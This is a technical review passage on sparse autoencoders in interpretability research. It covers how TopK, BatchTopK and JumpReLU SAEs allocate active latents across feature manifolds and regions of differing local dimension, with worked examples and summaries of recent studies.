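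In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tested whether SAEs tile when the number of active latents isn't fixed. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1, and the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, which matches the opposite pairs described above. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

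This is probably because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent uses a bias or threshold to pick out a narrow range of angles, and the right setting depends on the activation's length. TopK compares latents on the same activation, so length makes no difference in the calculation above. The reassuring result from Michaud and colleagues may therefore not apply to TopK. In a synthetic test in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with four active latents divided shapes into local regions, whereas a design that activates directions in groups of four covered each shape with one group.

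Tiling a manifold uses latents that could represent other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, where the most common feature was a manifold on which adding latents always kept reducing the loss, and all other features were single directions. The SAE learned only 3 million features. They could not establish whether this happens in real SAEs. Heavy tiling should produce many latents with almost identical directions, but they found few of these in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

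### Support switching

When an SAE tiles a region, similar activations can get different latents. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *Priors in Time*. They assume that the activations lie on a smooth manifold, that the SAE uses $K$ latents on each activation, and that its error is low. The tangent space at an activation $x$ is the flat space that best approximates the manifold near $x$. Let $m(x)$ be its dimension. The proposition is that if $K \le m(x)$, some neighbourhood of $x$ contains two activations with different sets of active latents.

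The proof is by contradiction. Suppose all activations near $x$ have the same support. The decoder is linear for a given support, so its outputs there have at most $K$ dimensions, while the activations vary in $m(x)$ dimensions. If $m(x)$ is larger than $K$, the outputs miss at least one direction in which the activations vary, so the error cannot be low.

This argument does not cover the case $K = m(x)$. Lubana and colleagues include that case in their main text, but the proof in their appendix requires $K < m(x)$. A straight line segment is a counterexample to the main-text version. If every activation is a multiple of one direction, with strengths between 1 and 2, the dimension is one, and a single latent reconstructs every activation perfectly without switching. Bending the segment could force a switch, but curvature would be the cause.

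The condition of low error also needs a number, because two activations that are close enough together can always share a support at little cost. Suppose activations evenly fill a flat $m$-dimensional ball of radius $R$. A fixed support of $K$ latents can account for only $K$ of the $m$ directions, so the mean squared error is at least

$$\frac{(m-K)\,R^2}{m+2}$$

With $m = 2$ and $K = 1$, this is $R^2/4$. If the SAE's mean squared error on such a disc is 0.01, it can use one support throughout only if the disc's radius is at most 0.2. A more accurate SAE therefore has smaller patches that share a support.

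Allowing as many active latents as the region has dimensions does not prevent switching, but the switches can be gradual. With the four compass directions and two active latents, the east latent fades to zero before the west latent replaces it, so neither value jumps. With sixteen directions and one active latent, when an activation crosses the midpoint between two neighboring directions, one latent drops from 0.98 to zero and the other jumps from zero to 0.98. Two almost identical activations on either side of that midpoint therefore share no active latent, even though two activations 20 degrees apart may share one.

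According to Lubana and colleagues, the local geometry gets lost, meaning that distances between sets of latent values no longer match distances between activations. They think this matters for language because they found that dimension rises as a text goes on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later study with Lubana among its authors, argues that if the error is low, the latents together must still preserve the geometry, since the decoder can rebuild the activation from them. But the geometry may be hard to find, because someone who examines one latent at a time will see a narrow slice of a continuous quantity and may mistake it for a separate concept.

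The choice of slices can also be arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses a different set of latents for some activations. So the data and the dictionary together may not determine which latents should be active.

### Where active count and local dimension differ

Features of constant strength, like the third one in the earlier toy sum, add nothing to local dimension. If every activation in a region contains the same 20 features at the same strengths, the dimension is zero. The SAE could represent the activation with 20 latents, each also useful elsewhere, or with a single latent that points along the sum. The single latent is enough for perfect reconstruction, but the 20 latents better explain what the model represents. An SAE whose active count followed local dimension would have to merge the features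 here. This is a serious objection to using dimension as a target, since researchers train SAEs to separate features.

Curvature can also make the number of latents a region needs differ from its dimension, because a one-dimensional path can bend through many directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to track the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variance.

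Their dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its latents responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The curve is one-dimensional but spans about six dimensions. Together the ten latents reconstructed it closely, with slight kinks, and only two or three were active at a time. The model uses this curve, since the predicted line breaks changed when Gurnee and colleagues changed only the six-dimensional part of an activation.

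The two active latents fit the rule for flat regions more closely once the feature's strength is taken into account. Gurnee and colleagues point out that every feature has a strength. If the strength varies along with the count, the curve sweeps out a two-dimensional sheet, and each piece of the sheet between neighbouring directions needs two latents. More generally, an SAE can approximate a curved region of dimension $m$ with $m+1$ active latents by interpolating between neighbouring directions. It can also use one fixed group of latents for the whole region, but the number it needs then depends on how many dimensions the region spans.

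Related concepts can also raise the number of active latents. A model might represent both "fruit" and "apple" when it reads about an apple. If the two strengths always rise and fall together, the activations vary along one direction, yet two latents may be active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that training discourages this because the sparsity penalty is higher when both latents are active. The parent latent, "fruit", may therefore stay off for some apples, a failure known as feature absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that even when both are active, a stronger child latent, "apple", tends to weaken the parent.

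The penalty can also push the other way and replace several children with their parent. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this happens in a simple model where $c$ child concepts are present at once and leaving out each one's own latent adds $\alpha^2$ to the squared error. Coding the children separately costs $c\lambda$, and using only the parent costs $\lambda + c\alpha^2$. The parent is cheaper when

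$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}$$

With two children and $\alpha^2 = 0.1$, the best number of active latents falls from two to one when $\lambda$ rises past 0.2, even though the activations and their dimension stay the same.

### Concept manifolds in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these solutions SAEs learn. They distinguish a shape's intrinsic dimension from the number of dimensions it spans. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and spans 2 dimensions, a helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and spans 3, and their version of a torus has intrinsic dimension 2 and spans 4. They say an SAE captures a shape if a fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans. Otherwise, the SAE may shatter the shape, using almost entirely different latents for different parts, or dilute it, using many overlapping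 latents with no compact group that can reconstruct the whole shape.

They prove that capture is possible when the dictionary contains the right $q$ directions and no two of its directions overlap by more than $1/(2q-1)$, which is one third for a circle and one seventh for the torus. The theorem replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal search for the best latents. This search can give latents negative values, so the result does not directly apply to ordinary SAEs.

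A controlled test placed 48 shapes of eight kinds in a 128-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by summing points from four random shapes. TopK SAEs with 512 latents were then trained on these activations, with $k$ from 3 to 25. Capture was best near $k = 4$, the number of shapes present. This is well below the dimension of the data, since the dimensions of four shapes add up to about 6.5 on average and the shapes together span about 10.5. A second test grouped latents that tend to be active together, and these groups matched the true shapes most cleanly when $k$ was between about 8 and 16. The best $k$ therefore depended on the measure, and only the second gave a best value near the number of dimensions spanned.

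Bhalla and colleagues then studied nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including temperature, colour, age and the days of the week. For each concept, they collected activations from sentences that differed mainly in the concept's value. They trained SAEs of five designs and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then selected the most useful latents for each concept one by one and measured how much of the concept's variation those latents could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept spans, which they interpret as dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

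Part of this excess may come from the test itself. As the compass example showed, four latents can reconstruct a circle around the bias perfectly. But if the test allows only two of them, say east and north, they cover just the positive half of each axis and explain 50% of the variance. The method for picking latents would not then add west and south, because it ignores any direction along a line it has already used. A perfect solution would therefore fail the test. The effect should be smaller for concepts whose activations all lie to one side of the bias, and it does not explain the localised responses to years.

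The individual latents differed a lot between SAEs, but within a given concept, the SAEs' latent values arranged the activations in much the same way. This suggests that the shape of the arrangement comes from the language model, while the number of latents that represent it depends largely on the SAE.

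## What a fixed number of latents does to data of mixed dimension

If a TopK SAE has $k = 8$, an activation from a region that needs 20 latents gets too few, so either the error is high or the SAE tiles the region. An activation from a region that needs 3 latents has 5 spare slots. Weak latents that fit noise may fill these slots, or the SAE may split one factor across several latents. Experiments have shown the failure from too few latents, though mostly on artificial data. There is some evidence that spare slots fill up, but the claim that the latents in them fit noise is mostly an assertion.

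### Five clusters of different dimension

In the most direct test, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Each cluster varied equally in all of its directions, and all five had the same total variance. The smaller clusters' directions were also directions of the larger ones.

They trained four kinds of SAE on these points, each with 512 latents: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK with $k$ from 4 to 256, and SpaDE, a design of their own that chooses latents by distance from the activation. They then measured the number of active latents and the normalised error for each cluster.

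The TopK SAEs used the same number of latents on every cluster, and their error rose with the cluster's dimension. The error on a cluster fell below 20% only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. The other three designs used more latents on clusters of higher dimension, to different degrees, and kept the error below 20% on nearly all clusters in most settings. In one setting, SpaDE's number of active latents almost equalled the dimension of each cluster.

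The match between $k$ and dimension is only approximate, because the tests used powers of two for $k$ and each cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two. For the largest cluster, they included no value between 64 and 128. If an SAE used one fixed set of $k$ perpendicular directions for a whole cluster of dimension $d$, its error would be $1 - k/d$, which falls below 20% when $k$ exceeds $0.8d$. The largest cluster would then need 101 latents, which these tests could not distinguish from 127.

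In principle, TopK can do much better than that, because it can choose different latents for different activations. Suppose the clusters are centred on the decoder bias, and the dictionary has a pair of opposite latents for each of the 126 directions, or 252 in all. TopK then keeps the $k$ coordinates that are furthest from zero on each activation. For normally distributed coordinates, the error on the largest cluster would be:

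| $k$ | Error with one fixed set of directions | Error with the $k$ largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87% | 49% |
| 32 | 75% | 27% |
| 64 | 49% | 7% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% |

The trained SAEs were still above 20% at $k = 64$, where this simple dictionary would reach 7%. So part of the failure seems to come from the learned dictionaries, not just from the limit on active latents. The clusters also had different centres, which probably made the task harder.

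A shared $k$ still uses latents poorly on such data. With one fixed set of directions per cluster and $k = 32$, the error would be zero on the three smallest clusters, 48% on the fourth and 75% on the fifth, for an average of 25%. Giving the clusters 6, 14, 30, 62 and 48 latents would keep the average count at 32 and cut the average error to 12%.

An SAE with too few active latents per token can still reconstruct a low-dimensional region with little error by tiling it, as in the circle example. Tiling 126 dimensions that finely would take far more than 512 latents. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE with one active latent per token and an unlimited dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly, but they call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

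### What each encoder assumes

Hindupur and colleagues explain these differences using what they call a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. For a latent to represent one concept, its receptive field should contain all the activations that carry that concept and no others. The possible shapes of receptive fields therefore limit which concepts an SAE can isolate.

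A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds some value, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent has the same kind of receptive field, and its threshold only moves the boundary. Both encoders can therefore isolate a concept only if it is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates it from everything else.

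A TopK latent is active when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest. If the encoder has no bias after its weights, doubling an activation's length doubles every pre-activation, so their order doesn't change. Each latent's receptive field is then a set of cones that meet at one point, so TopK can separate concepts that differ in angle but not concepts that differ only in length.

The claim that TopK assumes equal dimension follows from its fixed number of active latents and does not depend on these shapes. ReLU and JumpReLU do not fix that number.

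A second experiment tested the claims about shape. It used six clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. No straight line can separate a near cluster from the others, because its centre lies inside the triangle formed by the three far centres. The experiment scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's active cases that belong to the cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster on which the latent is active). The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a far cluster but never above 0.5 for a near one, which is the score of a latent active on the near cluster and both its neighbours.

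TopK had mediocre scores on both kinds of cluster, although it reached a lower error than the other designs. According to Hindupur and colleagues, it did so by using just two latents as axes for the whole plane. These axes describe two-dimensional data efficiently, but neither latent identifies a cluster. Having enough latents for the dimension doesn't guarantee that they match the concepts a researcher has in mind.

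### Parts of speech and images

In a follow-up, Hindupur and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sentences from a formal grammar that resembles English, with subject-verb-object order. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on the 128-entry activations from the middle of the network, and treated each part of speech as a concept.

The activations formed a cluster for each part of speech. These clusters differed in effective dimension (the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of a cluster's variance) and in the value of $k$ at which TopK's error fell below 5%. This is better evidence than the five clusters, because the differences in dimension arose in training and the experimenters did not choose them. However, there are only a few parts of speech, and their clusters may differ in other ways that affect the error, such as how quickly the variance falls off across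 principal components.

The last test used DINOv2, an image model, and photographs from ten classes, including churches, chainsaws and golf balls. The SAEs had only 200 latents. In the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, latents associated with different classes were often active together, while in SpaDE this happened only for certain pairs. SpaDE also had the latents that best matched single classes. These results support the argument about the shapes of receptive fields, but the test did not compare the classes' dimensions or the $k$ that each one needed, so it does not show whether a fixed count fails when dimension varies.

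### When there are slots to spare

In a TopK SAE that also applies ReLU, $k$ is the maximum number of active latents. For the toy activation from the first section, the fifth-largest pre-activation is −0.3, so with $k = 5$ ReLU sets it to zero and only four latents are active.

It is less clear how often slots stay empty. Gao and colleagues considered it rare, but *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the $k$-th largest pre-activation is often negative when $k$ is large. Its main SAEs had 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, and were trained on activations from GPT-2 Small. Some of the disagreement may come from its test inputs, which were activations averaged over a whole text, whereas the SAEs were trained on single-token activations.

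TopK's basic training loss doesn't reward using fewer than $k$ latents. One latent active at 2.0 gives the same reconstruction as two latents with the same direction active at 1.0 each, so the loss is the same. JumpReLU's penalty would add $\lambda$ for the second latent. If the second latent points in a slightly different direction and reduces the error at all, TopK training favours using it.

The five-cluster experiment shows slots filling up in this way. Hindupur and colleagues applied ReLU before selecting the largest values, so the six-dimensional cluster could have used fewer latents than the others, but it used as many as the 126-dimensional one. This may be partly because the clusters have different centres, which an SAE has to reconstruct along with the variation around them. The experiment doesn't show that the extra latents did harm, because the lower-dimensional clusters also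 had the lowest error.

The earlier example, based on the model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, illustrates the argument about noise. Each activation has a stable component plus weak random variation in 100 directions. With latents for both signs of every direction, TopK with $k = 4$ keeps the stable component and the three random values furthest from zero. Those three account for almost a fifth of the random variation, so keeping them reduces the error. But the three that are kept change by chance from one activation to the next, so a researcher who tried to interpret them would be interpreting noise.

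It is less clear how often this happens in language models. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which proposes choosing the number of active latents based on the complexity of the text, gives overfitting on simple inputs as one reason not to use a fixed $k$. Its example does not illustrate this problem, because the fixed count is 80 and the adaptive count ranges from 103 to 394, so even the simplest inputs got more latents than the fixed rule allowed.

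There is better evidence that spare active latents split real structure. In the four-shape test by Bhalla and colleagues, a high $k$ made many redundant latents active at each point, and individual latents became less specific. The added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.00001 per coordinate, so the extra latents must have been dividing up the shapes themselves.

In real activations, a high $k$ also seems to make latents less useful, even though the reconstruction error keeps falling. Gao and colleagues checked whether any single latent could predict the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no questions about properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language. As $k$ rose, the scores improved and then got worse. They were poor at $k = 512$, which is two thirds of the number of entries in a GPT-2 Small activation. At that point, many latents are active on a large share of tokens.

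Huang and colleagues measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Rare latents, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, stayed active in 65% of cases at $k = 32$, 59% at $k = 64$ and 50% at $k = 128$, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Dictionary size made little difference. The weakest selected latents were the least stable. Of the eighth of cases closest to the selection cut-off, 94% were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the eighth furthest above it.

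We would expect this if raising $k$ fills slots with weak latents selected partly by chance. But some rare latents may respond to particular words, which a paraphrase is supposed to change. These tests also vary $k$ for all texts at once, so they show that a high $k$ has drawbacks, but not that these mainly affect tokens from low-dimensional regions.

### Activations that mix many features

Unlike language model activations, the clusters in the main experiment vary equally in all of their directions, so leaving out any one direction adds the same error. If each direction instead had half the variance of the one before, three directions would capture at least 87.5% of the variance, whether the cluster had 6 dimensions or 126, and $k = 3$ would bring the error below 20% in both cases. If variance fell steeply enough from one direction to the next, differences in dimension would hardly affect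 the best $k$.

Second, each point belongs to exactly one cluster, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. They argue that their account of what each encoder assumes still holds when concepts overlap, although latents for different concepts should then be active together more often.

A fixed $k$ fits much better when many features are active at once, because their dimensions partly average out. Suppose each feature has dimension 1 or 3 with equal probability. If an activation has one feature, its dimension is either 1 or 3, and no single $k$ suits both. If it has 25 independent features, the total dimension averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of activations need between 45 and 55 latents. A fixed $k$ of 50 would be roughly right for most of them.

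The number of features may also vary between tokens, and a large difference in that number would not average out. The clearest case is the beginning-of-sequence token, whose activation carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK activates very few latents on this token, while TopK activates as many as on any other.

The four-shape test by Bhalla and colleagues mixes shapes within each activation, but the total dimension varies little. Every activation contained exactly four shapes of dimension 1 or 2, so the total was usually between 5 and 8. The test therefore shows what happens when $k$ is too low or too high for all of the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs that can vary their number of active latents also diluted concepts over too many latents, which suggests that fixing the number is not the only cause of dilution.

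The same SAEs give a rough idea of how much reconstruction a fixed number costs on real activations. With 32,768 latents, TopK and BatchTopK explained these shares of the variance:

| Latents per token (average for BatchTopK) | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| 128 | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| 256 | 86.2% | 88.3% |

The differences between TopK and BatchTopK are small at 64 and 128, and TopK is slightly ahead in one case. BatchTopK has a clearer advantage at 256. Each figure comes from a single SAE, so the small differences may be due to chance. Bussmann and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for BatchTopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

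*SoftSAE* (2026) compared TopK, BatchTopK and its own method, which predicts a count of latents for each input, on embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. Across five sparsity levels between 60 and 220 latents, TopK reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than the other two methods. A CLIP embedding summarises a whole image or caption, so the number of latents needed may vary less between embeddings than between single tokens of text.

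## One threshold for all tokens: penalties, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

A designer can let the number of active latents vary from token to token by setting the same penalty per active latent on every token and activating only the latents that reduce the error by more than the penalty. JumpReLU and BatchTopK both approximate this rule, and they usually reconstruct activations at least as well as TopK, which fixes the number of latents. But they select latents by the size of their values, so a token from a high-dimensional region can end up with fewer latents than a token from a low-dimensional one.

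### A common price

When each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, activating a latent for a single direction lowers the total loss only if the latent's squared value exceeds $\lambda$, as in the first section. If all the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the same test applies to each latent separately. With $\lambda = 0.09$, the threshold is 0.3, so an activation with coordinates 0.9, 0.35 and 0.2 gets two active latents, and one with six coordinates of 0.4 gets six.

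JumpReLU SAEs learn this rule from the L0 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how the average loss changes as the threshold $\theta_i$ of latent $i$ rises:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small change in the threshold affects. The expectation is the average error that the latent removes on those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it adds. Training moves the threshold until the error removed equals the penalty. For a lone direction, this gives $\theta_i^2 = \lambda$, the same rule as above.

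The penalty $\lambda$ is the same for all latents, but their best thresholds can differ. Suppose that when a latent's pre-activation is just above the threshold, its direction is present at that strength on only three quarters of tokens and absent on the rest. Activating the latent removes $\theta^2$ of error on the first group and adds $\theta^2$ on the rest, so the error falls by $\theta^2/2$ on average. With $\lambda = 0.09$, the best threshold is then about 0.42, compared with 0.3 if the direction were always present.

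Only tokens with a pre-activation close to the threshold help set it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from a window 0.001 wide, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used the same window for a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs. They found that a wide window biases the slope estimates, while a very narrow one makes them so noisy that the thresholds fail to train.

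With a fixed $\lambda$, the average L0 is known only after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried another penalty, where $s$ is the active count on a token and $T$ is a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{s}{T} - 1\right)^2$$

As written, this penalty no longer treats an additional latent the same way on every token. Activating one more latent changes the penalty by $\lambda(2(s-T)+1)/T^2$, which is negative when the token is below the target and grows as the count rises. Averaged over tokens, the penalty includes the variance of $s$ divided by $T^2$, so it discourages any variation in the count. Yet at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs had about the same error for a given average L0 as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. This would suggest that varying the count does little to reduce error at that layer, unless the code averages $s$ over a batch before squaring.

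### How BatchTopK selects latents

During training, BatchTopK pools the pre-activations of all $n$ tokens in a batch, keeps the $n \times k$ largest and sets the others to zero. It has no sparsity penalty and learns no thresholds. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations. With $k = 32$ and 12,288 latents, the SAE keeps 131,072 of about 50 million values in each batch. The loss is the squared error plus a small term, borrowed from TopK, that revives latents that have stopped activating.

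For example, suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$. The first is the toy activation from the first section, whose useful pre-activations are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The second has 0.9 and 0.2. TopK keeps two values on each token, so it drops the 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. BatchTopK keeps 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, drops the 0.2 and has a squared error of 0.04.

Under this rule, the latents active on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. That is awkward after training, when a researcher may want to analyse a single sentence. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection at inference (when the trained SAE is in use) with one threshold for all latents and tokens:

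$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ after selection in batch $X$. The formula takes the smallest value kept in each batch and averages it over many batches. The result is a JumpReLU SAE in which every latent has the same threshold.

The method first appeared in a July 2024 blog post, *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*. On GPT-2 Small, the fixed threshold gave slightly better results than selection within each batch, probably because a single batch's cut-off is a noisy version of the same threshold. Applying BatchTopK's rule to an SAE trained with TopK, or the reverse, worked poorly, possibly because TopK compares latents only on the same token, so its training doesn't push latent values to be comparable between tokens.

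The post also suggested tracking the cut-off with a running average during training. The Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE*, part of a public code library, does this and uses the final value at inference. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also takes its threshold from training statistics, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes a global threshold in its standard description of the method. A fixed threshold no longer guarantees an average of $k$ active latents per token, because more latents will exceed it on text that produces larger latent values than the training text did.

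### One price per token or one per batch

TopK also in effect penalises each active latent, but the size of the penalty differs between tokens. One can minimise the error under a limit on the number of active latents by adding $\lambda$ times that number to the error and adjusting $\lambda$ until the limit holds. Here $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for one more active latent. Lubana and colleagues apply this method to several SAE designs in an appendix. TopK limits each token separately and so has one multiplier per token, while BatchTopK has one per batch because it limits only the average. JumpReLU fixes the multiplier in advance and sets no limit.

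In the two-token batch above, TopK gives each token a different error threshold, meaning the reduction in squared error a latent must provide to be active. The first token's threshold is between 0.25 and 1.0, because a latent that would reduce the error by 0.25 is inactive and one that reduces it by 1.0 is active. The second token's threshold is at most 0.04, because a latent that reduces the error by only 0.04 is active. Moving one slot from the second token to the first therefore cuts the total error by 0.21. When both tokens have the same threshold, no such move can reduce the error. If the directions are perpendicular and the latent values are accurate, BatchTopK's selection has the lowest total squared error possible for that average number of active latents per token.

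Lubana and colleagues also write BatchTopK's implied penalty as $\lambda|s - k|$ for a token with $s$ active latents. This appears to be a mistake, because it would penalise a token for having fewer than $k$ active latents. Their constraint on the average number of active latents instead gives $\lambda(s - k)$, which is JumpReLU's penalty minus a constant. Each active latent adds $\lambda$ to this penalty, regardless of how many others are active.

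A researcher using JumpReLU sets the penalty for each active latent and measures the average number of active latents per token after training. With BatchTopK, the researcher sets that average, $k$, and the data determine the implicit penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, notes that setting $k$ directly makes automatic tuning unnecessary.

### Large values, not high dimension

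Applying the same sparsity penalty to every token does not give each token a number of active latents that matches its dimension. Suppose two tokens have activations of length 1. Token A's activation has two equal coordinates of 0.707, and token B's has 50 equal coordinates of 0.141. The dictionary has a latent for every coordinate, and all the latent directions are perpendicular.

| Average allowed per token | Rule | Token A: active latents, share captured | Token B: active latents, share captured | Total squared error |
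|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | TopK | 2, 100% | 10, 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 | Batch selection | 2, 100% | 18, 36% | 0.64 |
| 1 | TopK | 1, 50% | 1, 2% | 1.48 |
| 1 | Batch selection | 2, 100% | 0, 0% | 1.00 |

At an average of 10 slots per token, batch selection works as its designers hoped. Token A fills only two of its ten slots, so the other eight go to token B. At an average of 1, token A gets both slots and token B gets none, although B has 25 times as many dimensions. This still lowers the total error, because each of A's coordinates accounts for half of A's squared length, while each of B's accounts for only 2% of B's.

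The same reversal happens at a fixed threshold as the dimension rises. If a unit-length activation has $m$ equal coordinates, each one is $1/\sqrt{m}$. With a threshold of 0.3, all $m$ latents are active if $m$ is 11 or less, and none are if $m$ is 12 or more.

This reversal did not occur in the five-cluster experiment by Hindupur and colleagues. All their clusters had the same total variance, so a typical coordinate was about 4.6 times smaller in the 126-dimensional cluster than in the 6-dimensional one. JumpReLU still used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters, which suggests that its thresholds were low enough for many of the small coordinates to exceed them. A larger sparsity penalty could have reversed the order.

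### Variation spread over many directions

Equal coordinates make the cut-off unrealistically sharp. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses random coordinates instead. Its activations have a stable component of size $a$ plus random variation over $m$ other directions. This variation has an average squared length of $b^2$ in total and a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{m}$ in each direction.

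The paper proves that an L1 penalty suppresses this variation exponentially as $m$ grows. The squared latent values that represent the variation add up, on average, to at most this share of $b^2$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

An L1 penalty sets coordinates smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero, and $u$ is this cut-off divided by the standard deviation. If $b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $m = 100$, then $u$ is 3 and the share is at most 0.3%.

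The proof covers the L1 penalty, but the same calculation works for a plain threshold, which doesn't shrink the values it keeps. For a threshold of 0.3, $b = 1$ and latents for both signs of every direction, the averages are:

| Directions that share the variation | Latents active | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 95% |
| 16 | 3.7 | 70% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 400 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

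The number of active latents rises with local dimension, peaks at around 16 dimensions and then falls towards zero. A researcher who used this number to estimate local dimension would confuse a 4-dimensional region with a roughly 40-dimensional one.

TopK also suppresses thinly spread variation, but more slowly. According to the paper's theorem, $k$ active latents capture at most a fraction $k\,(2\ln(2m) + 2)/m$ of the variation spread over $m$ directions. With $k = 10$, this limit is 38% for 400 directions and 5% for 4,000. TopK almost always keeps the stable component. If $a = b = 1$ and $m = 100$, the chance that it drops this component is below $10^{-19}$, even with $k = 1$.

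How many latents BatchTopK keeps for a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, because the threshold adjusts to keep the average number of active latents per token at $k$. If every token had its variation spread over 100 directions and $k$ were 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.16 and the SAE would capture 44% of the variation. BatchTopK strongly suppresses such tokens only when other tokens in the batch have larger values.

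The paper's model, which it calls stylised, assumes a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions. A trained SAE may instead learn directions for common combinations and so represent the variation with fewer latents. In the paper's experiments, which covered 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, inserting a few associated words into other text activated between 45% and 90% of the latents that seemed to detect reasoning. These results are consistent with the theory but do not test it. An SAE may be more likely to learn latents for such words because they form a stable, low-dimensional signal, but also simply because they are common.

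### Longer activations get more latents

A common threshold also makes the number of active latents depend on the length of the activation. Without an encoder bias, doubling the length doubles every pre-activation. TopK still selects the same latents, but more pre-activations can exceed a fixed threshold.

Suppose two tokens both have 50 equal coordinates, but one has length 1 and the other length 2. With an average of 10 latents per token, TopK gives each token 10, and the total squared error is 0.8 + 3.2 = 4.0. Batch selection gives all 20 to the longer token, and the error is 1.0 + 2.4 = 3.4. The tokens have the same dimension, and if error were measured relative to each token's length, there would be no reason to give them different numbers of latents.

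Dividing every activation by its own length removes this difference. OpenAI's researchers did this for TopK, and the experiments in *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* used the same normalisation. Rajamanoharan et al. and Lieberum et al. instead divide all the activations from one place in the model by a single number. Raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so this makes training settings easier to reuse, but it keeps the differences between tokens.

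Even with unit-length inputs, the active count may still vary with scale, because many encoders, including the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, subtract the decoder bias from the activation first. The pre-activations then depend on the activation's distance from the bias, which can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 if the bias has length 0.8. A researcher should therefore check whether a high active count follows from this distance before attributing it to local dimension.

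Language models produce some extremely long activation vectors because a few entries have very large values. These massive activations occur at certain positions, especially the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that they can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well therefore explains most of the total variance even if it reconstructs everything else badly. The paper's TopK SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. On unnormalised activations, a small difference in total error between two selection rules may therefore hide a large difference in error along the directions that carry most of the content.

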